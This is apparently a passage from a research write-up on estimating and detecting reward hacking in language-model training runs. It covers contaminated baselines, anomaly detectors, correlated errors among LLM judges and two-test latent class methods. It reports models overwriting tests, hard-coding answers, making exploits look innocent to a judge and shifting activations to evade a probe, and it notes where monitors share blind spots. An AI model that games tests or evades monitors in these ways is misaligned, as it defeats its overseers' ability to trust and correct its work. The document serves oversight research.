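*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives the same relation in a slightly different form. The table shows the relation for a detector with a true AUC of 0.9.

| Gaming share in run A | Gaming share in run B | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0.66 |
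| 60% | 20% | 0.66 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.66 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.52 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 |

The comparison works as well when run B is 55% gamed as when it is perfectly clean, provided that run A's gamed share is 40 points higher in each case. It fails when the runs are too similar. If their gamed shares are equal, the runs have identical distributions, and comparing them reveals nothing.

Small differences in share also take many more responses to detect. With 300 responses from each run, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.024, so an observed 0.52 could easily be chance. For 0.52 to be two standard errors above 0.5, each run would need about 1,700 responses. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. In a simulated example, Metodiev and colleagues found that their method matched a detector trained on fully labelled data only when the samples were large and the proportions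 clearly different.

The relation also gives a lower bound on the difference in gaming shares for an observed AUC. If gaming is the only difference between the runs, an AUC of 0.66 on fresh responses implies that the shares differ by at least 32 percentage points, because $T$ can't exceed 1.

Someone still has to decide which run games more. Blanchard and colleagues note that the data fit equally well with the two classes swapped, so a detector trained the wrong way round would rank honest responses as the most suspicious. Choosing the right direction requires only a little outside information. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) describes a way to train a classifier on several unlabelled datasets when we know only which of two of them contains more positive cases. A counterfactual test on a few dozen tasks could show which of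 two runs games more.

A ranking doesn't supply a threshold either. Metodiev and colleagues suggest setting one with two smaller samples whose proportions are known. If a candidate threshold flags 50% of a sample with a gaming share of 60%, and 22% of a sample with a share of 20%, its detection rate $q$ and false alarm rate $r$ satisfy

$$0.6q + 0.4r = 0.50, \qquad 0.2q + 0.8r = 0.22.$$

The solution is a detection rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 8%. If the developer wrongly believed the first share was 50%, the same counts would give a detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 3%, so the developer needs quite accurate estimates of the shares.

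Comparing the two runs can sometimes reveal the share of gamed responses in each, $a$ in run A and $b$ in run B. Suppose one behaviour occurs only in gamed responses and another only in honest ones. The first is $a/b$ times as common in run A as in run B, and the second is $(1-a)/(1-b)$ times as common. If the most overrepresented behaviour in run A is three times as common there as in run B, and the most underrepresented is half as common, then $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 20%.

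This calculation needs irreducibility in both directions. If every behaviour occurs in both groups to some extent, the observed extremes will be milder, perhaps 2 and 0.6, and the estimates become 57% and 29%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the method finds the explanation with the most contamination that the data allow, so it tends to put the runs' shares closer together than they are.

### Differences between runs that have nothing to do with gaming

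All of this assumes that the runs differ only in their gaming shares. Suppose instead that both runs game 30% of the time, but the model in run A writes longer answers, so that a random response from run A is longer than one from run B 80% of the time. A classifier that uses only length gets an observed AUC of 0.80. If we took this as evidence of gaming, we would conclude that the gaming shares differ by at least 60 percentage points, when they are equal and the classifier has only detected a difference in writing style.

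Using the same tasks, prompts and tools in both runs removes many such differences. Comparing random seeds of a single training recipe removes more, but the seeds may have similar gaming shares, which weakens the signal. Seeds do sometimes diverge, as on Wong and colleagues' easier coding problems, and an evaluator could then compare a seed in which gaming became dominant with one in which it didn't. Early and late checkpoints of the same run are likely to differ more in gaming share, but also in skill.

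A different problem arises when there are multiple exploits. Suppose 30% of run A's responses overwrite the tests, and 30% of run B's responses hard-code the answers. The classifier will rate overwriting as most typical of run A, honest work as neutral, and hard-coding as least typical. A developer who took low scores as a sign of honesty would choose the hard-coded responses. The proof by Metodiev and colleagues covers only two classes. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) extends the theory to more, but requires a stricter form of irreducibility that applies to all the classes jointly. More classes also require more samples. The method by Kanamori and colleagues, for instance, needs at least as many samples as classes, so separating honest work from two exploits would require three runs with different mixtures.

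### What contamination costs anomaly detectors

Many monitors have only one sample to learn from. Researchers in anomaly detection, the search for items that differ from most of the data, have measured how badly detectors perform when that sample is contaminated. Their experiments use images, sensor readings and similar data, so the size of the losses may differ for model responses, but detectors will probably fail in the same ways.

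Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, try to make use of the unlabelled anomalies. They train a network with two losses (quantities that training reduces), one designed to be low for normal items and the other for anomalies. The user supplies an assumed share of anomalies, say 10%. The method then alternates between two updates:

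1. It scores every item by the difference between the two losses and labels the top 10% as anomalies.
2. It adjusts the network to reduce the anomaly loss on those items and the normal loss on the rest.

A softer version counts each suspected anomaly half towards each loss, so that a wrong label does less damage.

With 10% contamination on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary training lowered one detector's AUC from about 0.957 to 0.913, and latent outlier exposure brought it back to 0.949. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.850 and recovered to 0.929. Surveillance video was a harder test, with higher contamination:

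| Training method | 10% anomalies | 20% anomalies | 30% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Removing suspected anomalies | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| Latent outlier exposure, full labels | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Latent outlier exposure, half labels | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

The version with full labels collapsed at 20%, probably because its mistakes reinforced one another. If it labels normal frames as anomalies, the next update trains the network on those errors, and the next round of labels gets worse. Even the softer version lost about 0.15 in AUC between 10% and 30%.

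The method also needs an estimate of the contamination. On CIFAR-10, an estimate that was off by five percentage points lowered AUC by at most 0.014. That is reassuring if a developer can narrow the gaming share to between 5% and 15%, but much less so if the share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. *RoCA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to time series and improved on the same group's earlier method, which ignored contamination, by about 5% to 10%.

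A detector that is already trained can instead borrow information from elsewhere. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, take the detector's normality score $s(x)$ and add a second opinion $T(x)$ that doesn't depend on the contaminated data:

$$s'(x) = s(x) + \frac{T(x)}{\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives the second opinion more weight. For images, the second opinion came from CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text descriptions. Developers could similarly combine a monitor calibrated on a contaminated baseline with a judge's score.

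The results, all with 10% contamination, depended on the quality of the second opinion, and a weak judge could worsen a monitor that had withstood the contamination reasonably well. On one industrial dataset, combining a detector with an AUC of 0.731 and CLIP with 0.745 gave 0.777. On another, the adjustment lowered a good detector's AUC from 0.891 to 0.694, because CLIP alone scored only 0.657. Patra and Ben Taieb also devised a way to choose $\beta$ without labels, but in the second case it raised the AUC only to 0.728.

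Another option is to clean the data before training. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train a network to compress and reconstruct each item, and stop after ten rounds. Anomalies tend to have less stable reconstructions in these rounds, so the method removes the items whose reconstruction quality fluctuates unusually. It doesn't require knowing what share of the data is contaminated. Detectors trained on the remaining data had F1 scores 11.2% higher on average, in tests where contamination reached 41.2% on one dataset. But the researchers concede that the method isn't effective on highly contaminated data, and that it removes items even when there are no anomalies.

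Some detectors need no repair, while others fail after very little contamination. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on records from a water treatment testbed. They contaminated the normal training records, in amounts from 1% to 10%, with random attack records, attack records that looked fairly normal, or noise added to normal records. The table shows seven of the detectors.

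| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A sequence is hard to reconstruct | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Neighbouring records are sparse | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Other records lie in similar directions | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest record is far away | 0.848 | 0.648 |
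| One-class SVM | It lies outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | It departs from the main trends | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits isolate it quickly | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 of local outlier factor from 0.876 to 0.398, and that of nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335. Both detectors score a record by its closest neighbours, so a few similar attacks in the training data can make a new attack look normal. The F1 of detectors that summarise the whole dataset changed much less, because 1% of the records hardly affects the dataset's shape.

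The random split of the data may exaggerate the contrast, since it can put records from adjacent moments of one attack into both training and test sets. But gaming could easily have the same effect, because a model that has found an exploit tends to repeat it almost word for word. A monitor that looks for responses unlike anything in its baseline could miss an exploit even if it occurs there only a few times. Ozbek and colleagues also set every threshold with clean, labelled data, which a developer without a clean baseline doesn't have, so losses in practice could be larger.

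### When most responses are gamed

Few of these experiments use samples in which anomalies come close to a majority. According to Patra and Ben Taieb, studies of contaminated training data typically test levels from 0% to 20%, and the median share of anomalies in one collection of 57 image and text datasets is 5%. Starting models that game up to about 5% of the time fall within this range, but the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on Countdown, which later gamed about 40% of ordinary Python problems, fall outside it.

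Without labels, anomaly detectors can tell which group is anomalous only by assuming that it is the minority. The mixture equation still holds if $G$ and $H$ swap names and $e$ becomes $1-e$, so a sample with 10% gaming has the same form as one with 90%. Suppose latent outlier exposure separates the two groups well, but 90% of responses are gamed and the user has set the expected anomaly rate to 10%. The method will label the honest responses as anomalies and train on the gamed ones as normal. Its AUC would then be 0.05 instead of 0.95.

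Judges told to pick out outliers, as on the Patronus benchmark, can make a similar mistake. A reversed ranking is easy to correct if someone reads a few responses from each end.

Reading examples can't rescue a method that has failed to separate the groups, which is what happened to GRIFT once gaming passed 90%. The algorithm it uses, k-means, chooses the two clusters that leave the least variance inside them. If the average honest and gamed responses are a distance $d$ apart, splitting the sample into honest and gamed responses removes variance of

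$$e(1-e)d^2.$$

Responses also vary for other reasons, such as topic. If the largest such variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, cutting the sample in half along it removes about $0.64\sigma^2$ of variance. K-means makes whichever split removes more. At a gaming share of 50%, it separates honest from gamed responses if $d$ is greater than about $1.6\sigma$. The threshold rises to $2.9\sigma$ at 92% and $8\sigma$ at 99%. The clusters can therefore switch from gaming to topic as honest responses become rarer, even if $d$ stays the same. Clustering should have the same trouble when gaming is rare, because $e(1-e)$ is the same at 8% as at 92%.

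A second sample avoids this problem, because the contrast between runs depends on $a-b$. If 92% of a run's responses are gamed and the starting model games 5% of the time, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would have an observed AUC of 0.85, higher than for any pair of runs in the earlier table. If the starting model already gamed 90% of the time, the observed AUC would be only 0.51. In practice, some of the contrast could also come from the difference in skill between the trained model and the starting model.

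## Whether the runs, judges and tests compared fail on the same exploits

Every substitute for a clean baseline relies on a second source of information that fails in different cases from the first. A comparison between two runs can work despite a lot of gaming, but it fails if both runs game to the same extent. A second judge helps only when it is right about a response that the first got wrong, and hidden tests help only when they fail a program that gamed the visible ones.

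### Runs that find the same loophole

Training runs that differ only in their random seed often learn the same exploit. All ten runs that Wong and colleagues trained on harder coding problems learned to overwrite the tests. Two such runs differ only for the brief period when one has found the exploit and the other hasn't, so comparing them after that shows almost nothing.

When Wong and colleagues trained on easier problems, only six of ten seeds gamed. Extending the runs from 400 steps to 800 barely changed the gaming rates, so the other four seeds were probably not just slower to find the exploit. A developer might create a useful contrast by training a second run on easier problems and sampling both models on the same tasks.

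If seeds share an exploit, a detector that learns it from some seeds may also work on others. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on labelled outputs from three seeds, then used it to penalise gaming in reruns of those seeds and in seven new ones. The probe suppressed gaming in both groups, but in the new seeds only, the model also learned to shift its internal activations, which lowered the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

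Changing the recipe produces larger differences in timing. Deng and colleagues tested their simulator on eight recipes, and the one in which gaming apparently never reached half of rollouts had less than half the usual learning rate. Comparing it with a standard run would give a strong contrast in gaming, but the two models would also differ in how much they had learned. All the models in these experiments came from the Qwen3 family, and each environment had one planted loophole. The experiments can therefore show when an exploit becomes common, but not whether models trained in separate runs would exploit different loopholes if there were several.

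The evidence on model families is mixed. On Countdown, two models learned different exploits, but they also differed in size and training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) suggests that models from the same family at least behave alike once they game. In one of its settings, two Qwen coding models of different sizes acknowledged the exploit in about 70% of their gamed responses, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 0.4% and Gemma 3 12B in none. A monitor that relies on admissions would work about equally well on both Qwen models and fail on the other two.

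Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public text, which could lead them to the same exploits. A simpler explanation is that some loopholes are easy for any capable model to find, and none of these experiments can separate the two.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If 5% of responses are gamed and two judges flag nothing, they agree 100% of the time and are each 95% accurate, yet they detect none of the gaming. Competent judges also agree often just because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions.

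A better measure is how often two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated this from multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for the models' accuracy.

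Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the questions, since good models will agree on a right answer that the answer key marks wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models it tested got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong, and mentions faulty questions and shared training biases as possible causes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of judges gains from its size. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth

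$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so together they were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was correct 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, often on ambiguous items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

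*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result for product labelling, where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The full panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel was no better than its best judge.

Choosing judges from different families helps less than these correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two judges that miss fractions $m_1$ and $m_2$ of gamed responses. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a fraction

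$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Two judges that each miss 20% of exploits would both miss the same 4% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that to 8.2%. Keeping it at 0.36 but replacing one judge with another that misses 15% would help almost as much, reducing it to 8.1%.

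Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, within and across families, for probes that classified statements as true or false. Both probes accepted 9.8% of false statements within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families than within them.

Judges also share weaknesses in detecting gaming itself. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, the four strongest judges with full results were 98% to 100% accurate on responses that tampered with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% accurate on those that manipulated the surrounding environment. GPT-5 Nano was less accurate on reward-code tampering (58%) than on environment manipulation (79%). The contrast is uncertain because there were at most 43 examples of environment manipulation, but a weaker judge that misses different exploits might add more to a panel than another strong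 one.

Training can also create shared blind spots. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses that one judge flagged, the model learned to make its exploits look innocent. For example, it added explanations after the code and printed labelled test results. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training, all from other companies, fell by 30% to 34%, with wide margins of error.

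The researchers also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Those with 70% accuracy suppressed gaming at least as well as real judges and probes whose accuracy before training was 70% or higher. Random errors give a model no pattern to exploit, unlike a weakness that several judges share.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give different verdicts on 12% of responses, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one judge has an error rate of 6% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to an alarm that detects, without labels, when at least one judge falls short of a required accuracy. The alarm never gives false positives, but it can't detect failures when the judges make all the same mistakes.

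Gorbett and colleagues can detect some mistakes that models share by asking about opposite claims. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made an error, and this is clear without knowing the right answer. With the models equally inclined to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check proved that at least 11% were. A developer could similarly ask judges whether a response games the task and, separately, whether it is honest. But the check would miss the error if both judges consistently called a gamed response honest.

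### Reference tests with errors of their own

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy against hidden tests or careful labels, but these can also be wrong. For example, some *EvilGenie* tests rejected valid answers, and an agent on SWE-bench can tamper with the hidden tests' results.

A strict definition can also leave out real gaming. Deng and colleagues counted a program in one of their environments as gamed only if it passed all the examples in the prompt and none of the held-out tests. A program that hard-codes the examples and returns 0 for everything else would not count if even one held-out test had 0 as its answer, because it would pass that test.

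Errors in the reference make a detector look worse than it is if the detector doesn't share them. Suppose 20% of responses are gamed, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of honest responses. The hidden tests used as the reference have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently. Measured against them, the detector appears to catch 75% of gamed responses and flag 7% of honest ones. If only 2% of responses are gamed, it appears to catch 28%, because most of the responses that the tests label as gamed are honest.

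Shared errors, by contrast, make the detector look better than it is. If the tests and the detector miss the same 10% of gamed responses, and the tests make no other mistakes, the detector will appear to catch every gamed response.

Jiang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their first set of labels treated many failed attempts at gaming as honest. Some of their simpler probes had partly learned to recognise whether a response passed its tests. On problems with read-only tests, these probes had an AUC of 0.995 against the flawed labels. Completing the labels raised the number of gamed test examples from 4,323 to 5,466 and lowered the AUC to 0.977. This means the probes would rank a random honest response above a random gamed one about 2.3% of the time, rather than 0.5%. Two probes with more flexible designs still scored at least 0.995 against the completed labels.

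### Estimating accuracy without a perfect test

Doctors often have to evaluate a test for a disease when no perfect test exists. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough if researchers apply both to everyone in samples from two populations. Each person is positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four shares add up to one, so each population provides three independent frequencies, six in all. This matches the number of unknowns: the prevalence in each population, and each test's detection rate and false alarm rate.

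*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions the design depends on. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The two tests' errors must also be independent of each other among subjects with the disease, and separately among those without it.

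Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. The assumption of independence is also questionable for two skin tests. Hui and Walter considered it more reasonable for unrelated tests, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

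For gaming, the populations are training runs and the tests are detectors. Suppose 60% of run A's responses are gamed and 20% of run B's. Detector 1 catches 80% of gamed responses and flags 10% of honest ones, while detector 2 catches 70% and flags 5%. If the detectors' errors are independent, a developer who knows none of these numbers will see the following results.

| Flagged by | Run A | Run B |
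|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 33.8% | 11.6% |
| Detector 1 only | 18.2% | 12.4% |
| Detector 2 only | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Neither | 37.8% | 69.6% |

To recover the gaming shares $a$ and $b$, let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be each detector's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Two relations then lead to the answer:

1. Between the runs, detector 1's flag rate differs by $(a-b)J_1$ and detector 2's by $(a-b)J_2$. The observed differences are 0.28 and 0.26, and their product is 0.0728.
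2. Within a run, both detectors flag the same response more often than chance would predict. The excess is $a(1-a)J_1J_2$ in run A and $b(1-b)J_1J_2$ in run B. The observed values are $0.338 - 0.52\times0.44 = 0.1092$ and $0.116 - 0.24\times0.18 = 0.0728$.

Dividing each excess by the product from the first step removes the detectors' accuracy:

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{(a-b)^2} = 1.5, \qquad \frac{b(1-b)}{(a-b)^2} = 1.$$

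The solution is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. (Shares of 0.4 and 0.8 also fit, but only if both detectors flag honest responses more often than gamed ones.) The detectors' error rates follow from the first step, so the developer has recovered all six numbers without labelling any responses. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot identify gamed responses, but here the independence assumption supplies the missing information.

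### What happens when detectors share a blind spot

Suppose a quarter of the gaming in each run uses an exploit that neither detector can distinguish from honest work. The same calculation gives gaming shares of 45% and 15%, which count only the visible gaming. It also gives detection rates of 80% and 70%, although the true rates over all gaming are 63% and 54%. The six equations still fit exactly, so there is no sign of a problem in the data.

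In general, let $c$ be how much more often both detectors flag the same gamed response than they would if their errors were independent. The method then multiplies every gaming share by

$$\frac{J_1J_2}{J_1J_2 + c}.$$

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect, because the method makes the same mistake about the honest share. The table gives estimates for four cases with true shares of 60% and 20%. In the last two rows, each detector keeps its original error rates.

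| What the detectors share | Estimate for run A | Estimate for run B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% |
| Blindness to a quarter of gaming | 45% | 15% |
| Some misses (both miss 13% of gamed responses instead of 6%) | 52% | 17% |
| Some false alarms (both flag 3.5% of honest responses instead of 0.5%) | 62% | 25% |

Adding a third run can show whether two detectors behave the same way in each run, but not whether they miss the same exploits. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* evaluated two coronavirus tests in three populations, using nine frequencies to estimate seven unknowns. Applied to two detectors that share the same misses in every run, its method underestimates all three gaming shares by the same factor and still fits the data perfectly.

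A third detector is more useful. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three independent tests need only one population, since they give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Adding a second run gives enough spare frequencies to reveal some kinds of dependence, provided that the third detector can detect what the other two miss, because an exploit that all three miss is still counted as honest work.

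Asking one judge several times does not replace adding detectors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a related method that treats repeated answers from one model as independent. The method underestimated the model's total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. Accounting for the correlation between the answers raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on a balanced dataset.

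Despite these problems, the method may be better than trusting one detector completely. In medical simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as perfect did.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's design to machine-learning classifiers, but nobody appears to have published a study applying it to gaming detectors. The design requires each detector to have the same error rates in both runs, but judges in *It's Just a Small Weapon* caught different shares of gaming from different models. A judge of the final code and a probe of internal activations would be a more promising pair than two judges reading the same transcript, but the judge and the probe could still both miss an exploit that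 resembles honest work.

### Data that would test for independence

The most direct test is to run both detectors on responses already known to be gamed and count how many both miss. If their miss rates are 20% and 30%, as in the example, and their misses are independent, both should miss about 12 of 200 gamed responses. The moderate overlap in the table would produce about 26, far too many to be explained by chance. Counting the honest responses that both flag would reveal shared false alarms.

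The responses could come from planted exploits, or from CHERRL, where the judge's score without the bonus is available. Quan and colleagues have already run several judges on the same labelled responses, so an easy first test would be to compare those judges' verdicts on each response. They warn that the labels vary in quality, and the engineers who checked the Patronus benchmark did not always agree on which trajectories were gamed. If the labels miss the same exploits as the judges, this test will make the judges look more independent than they are.

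Known exploits may also be easier to detect than the ones in a new training run. A developer can check the new run directly by having people read a random sample of the responses that neither detector flagged. In the example with a shared blind spot, Hui and Walter's method would predict about 11 gamed responses among 200 unflagged ones from run A. The readers would find about 62 if they could recognise the exploit that both detectors missed.
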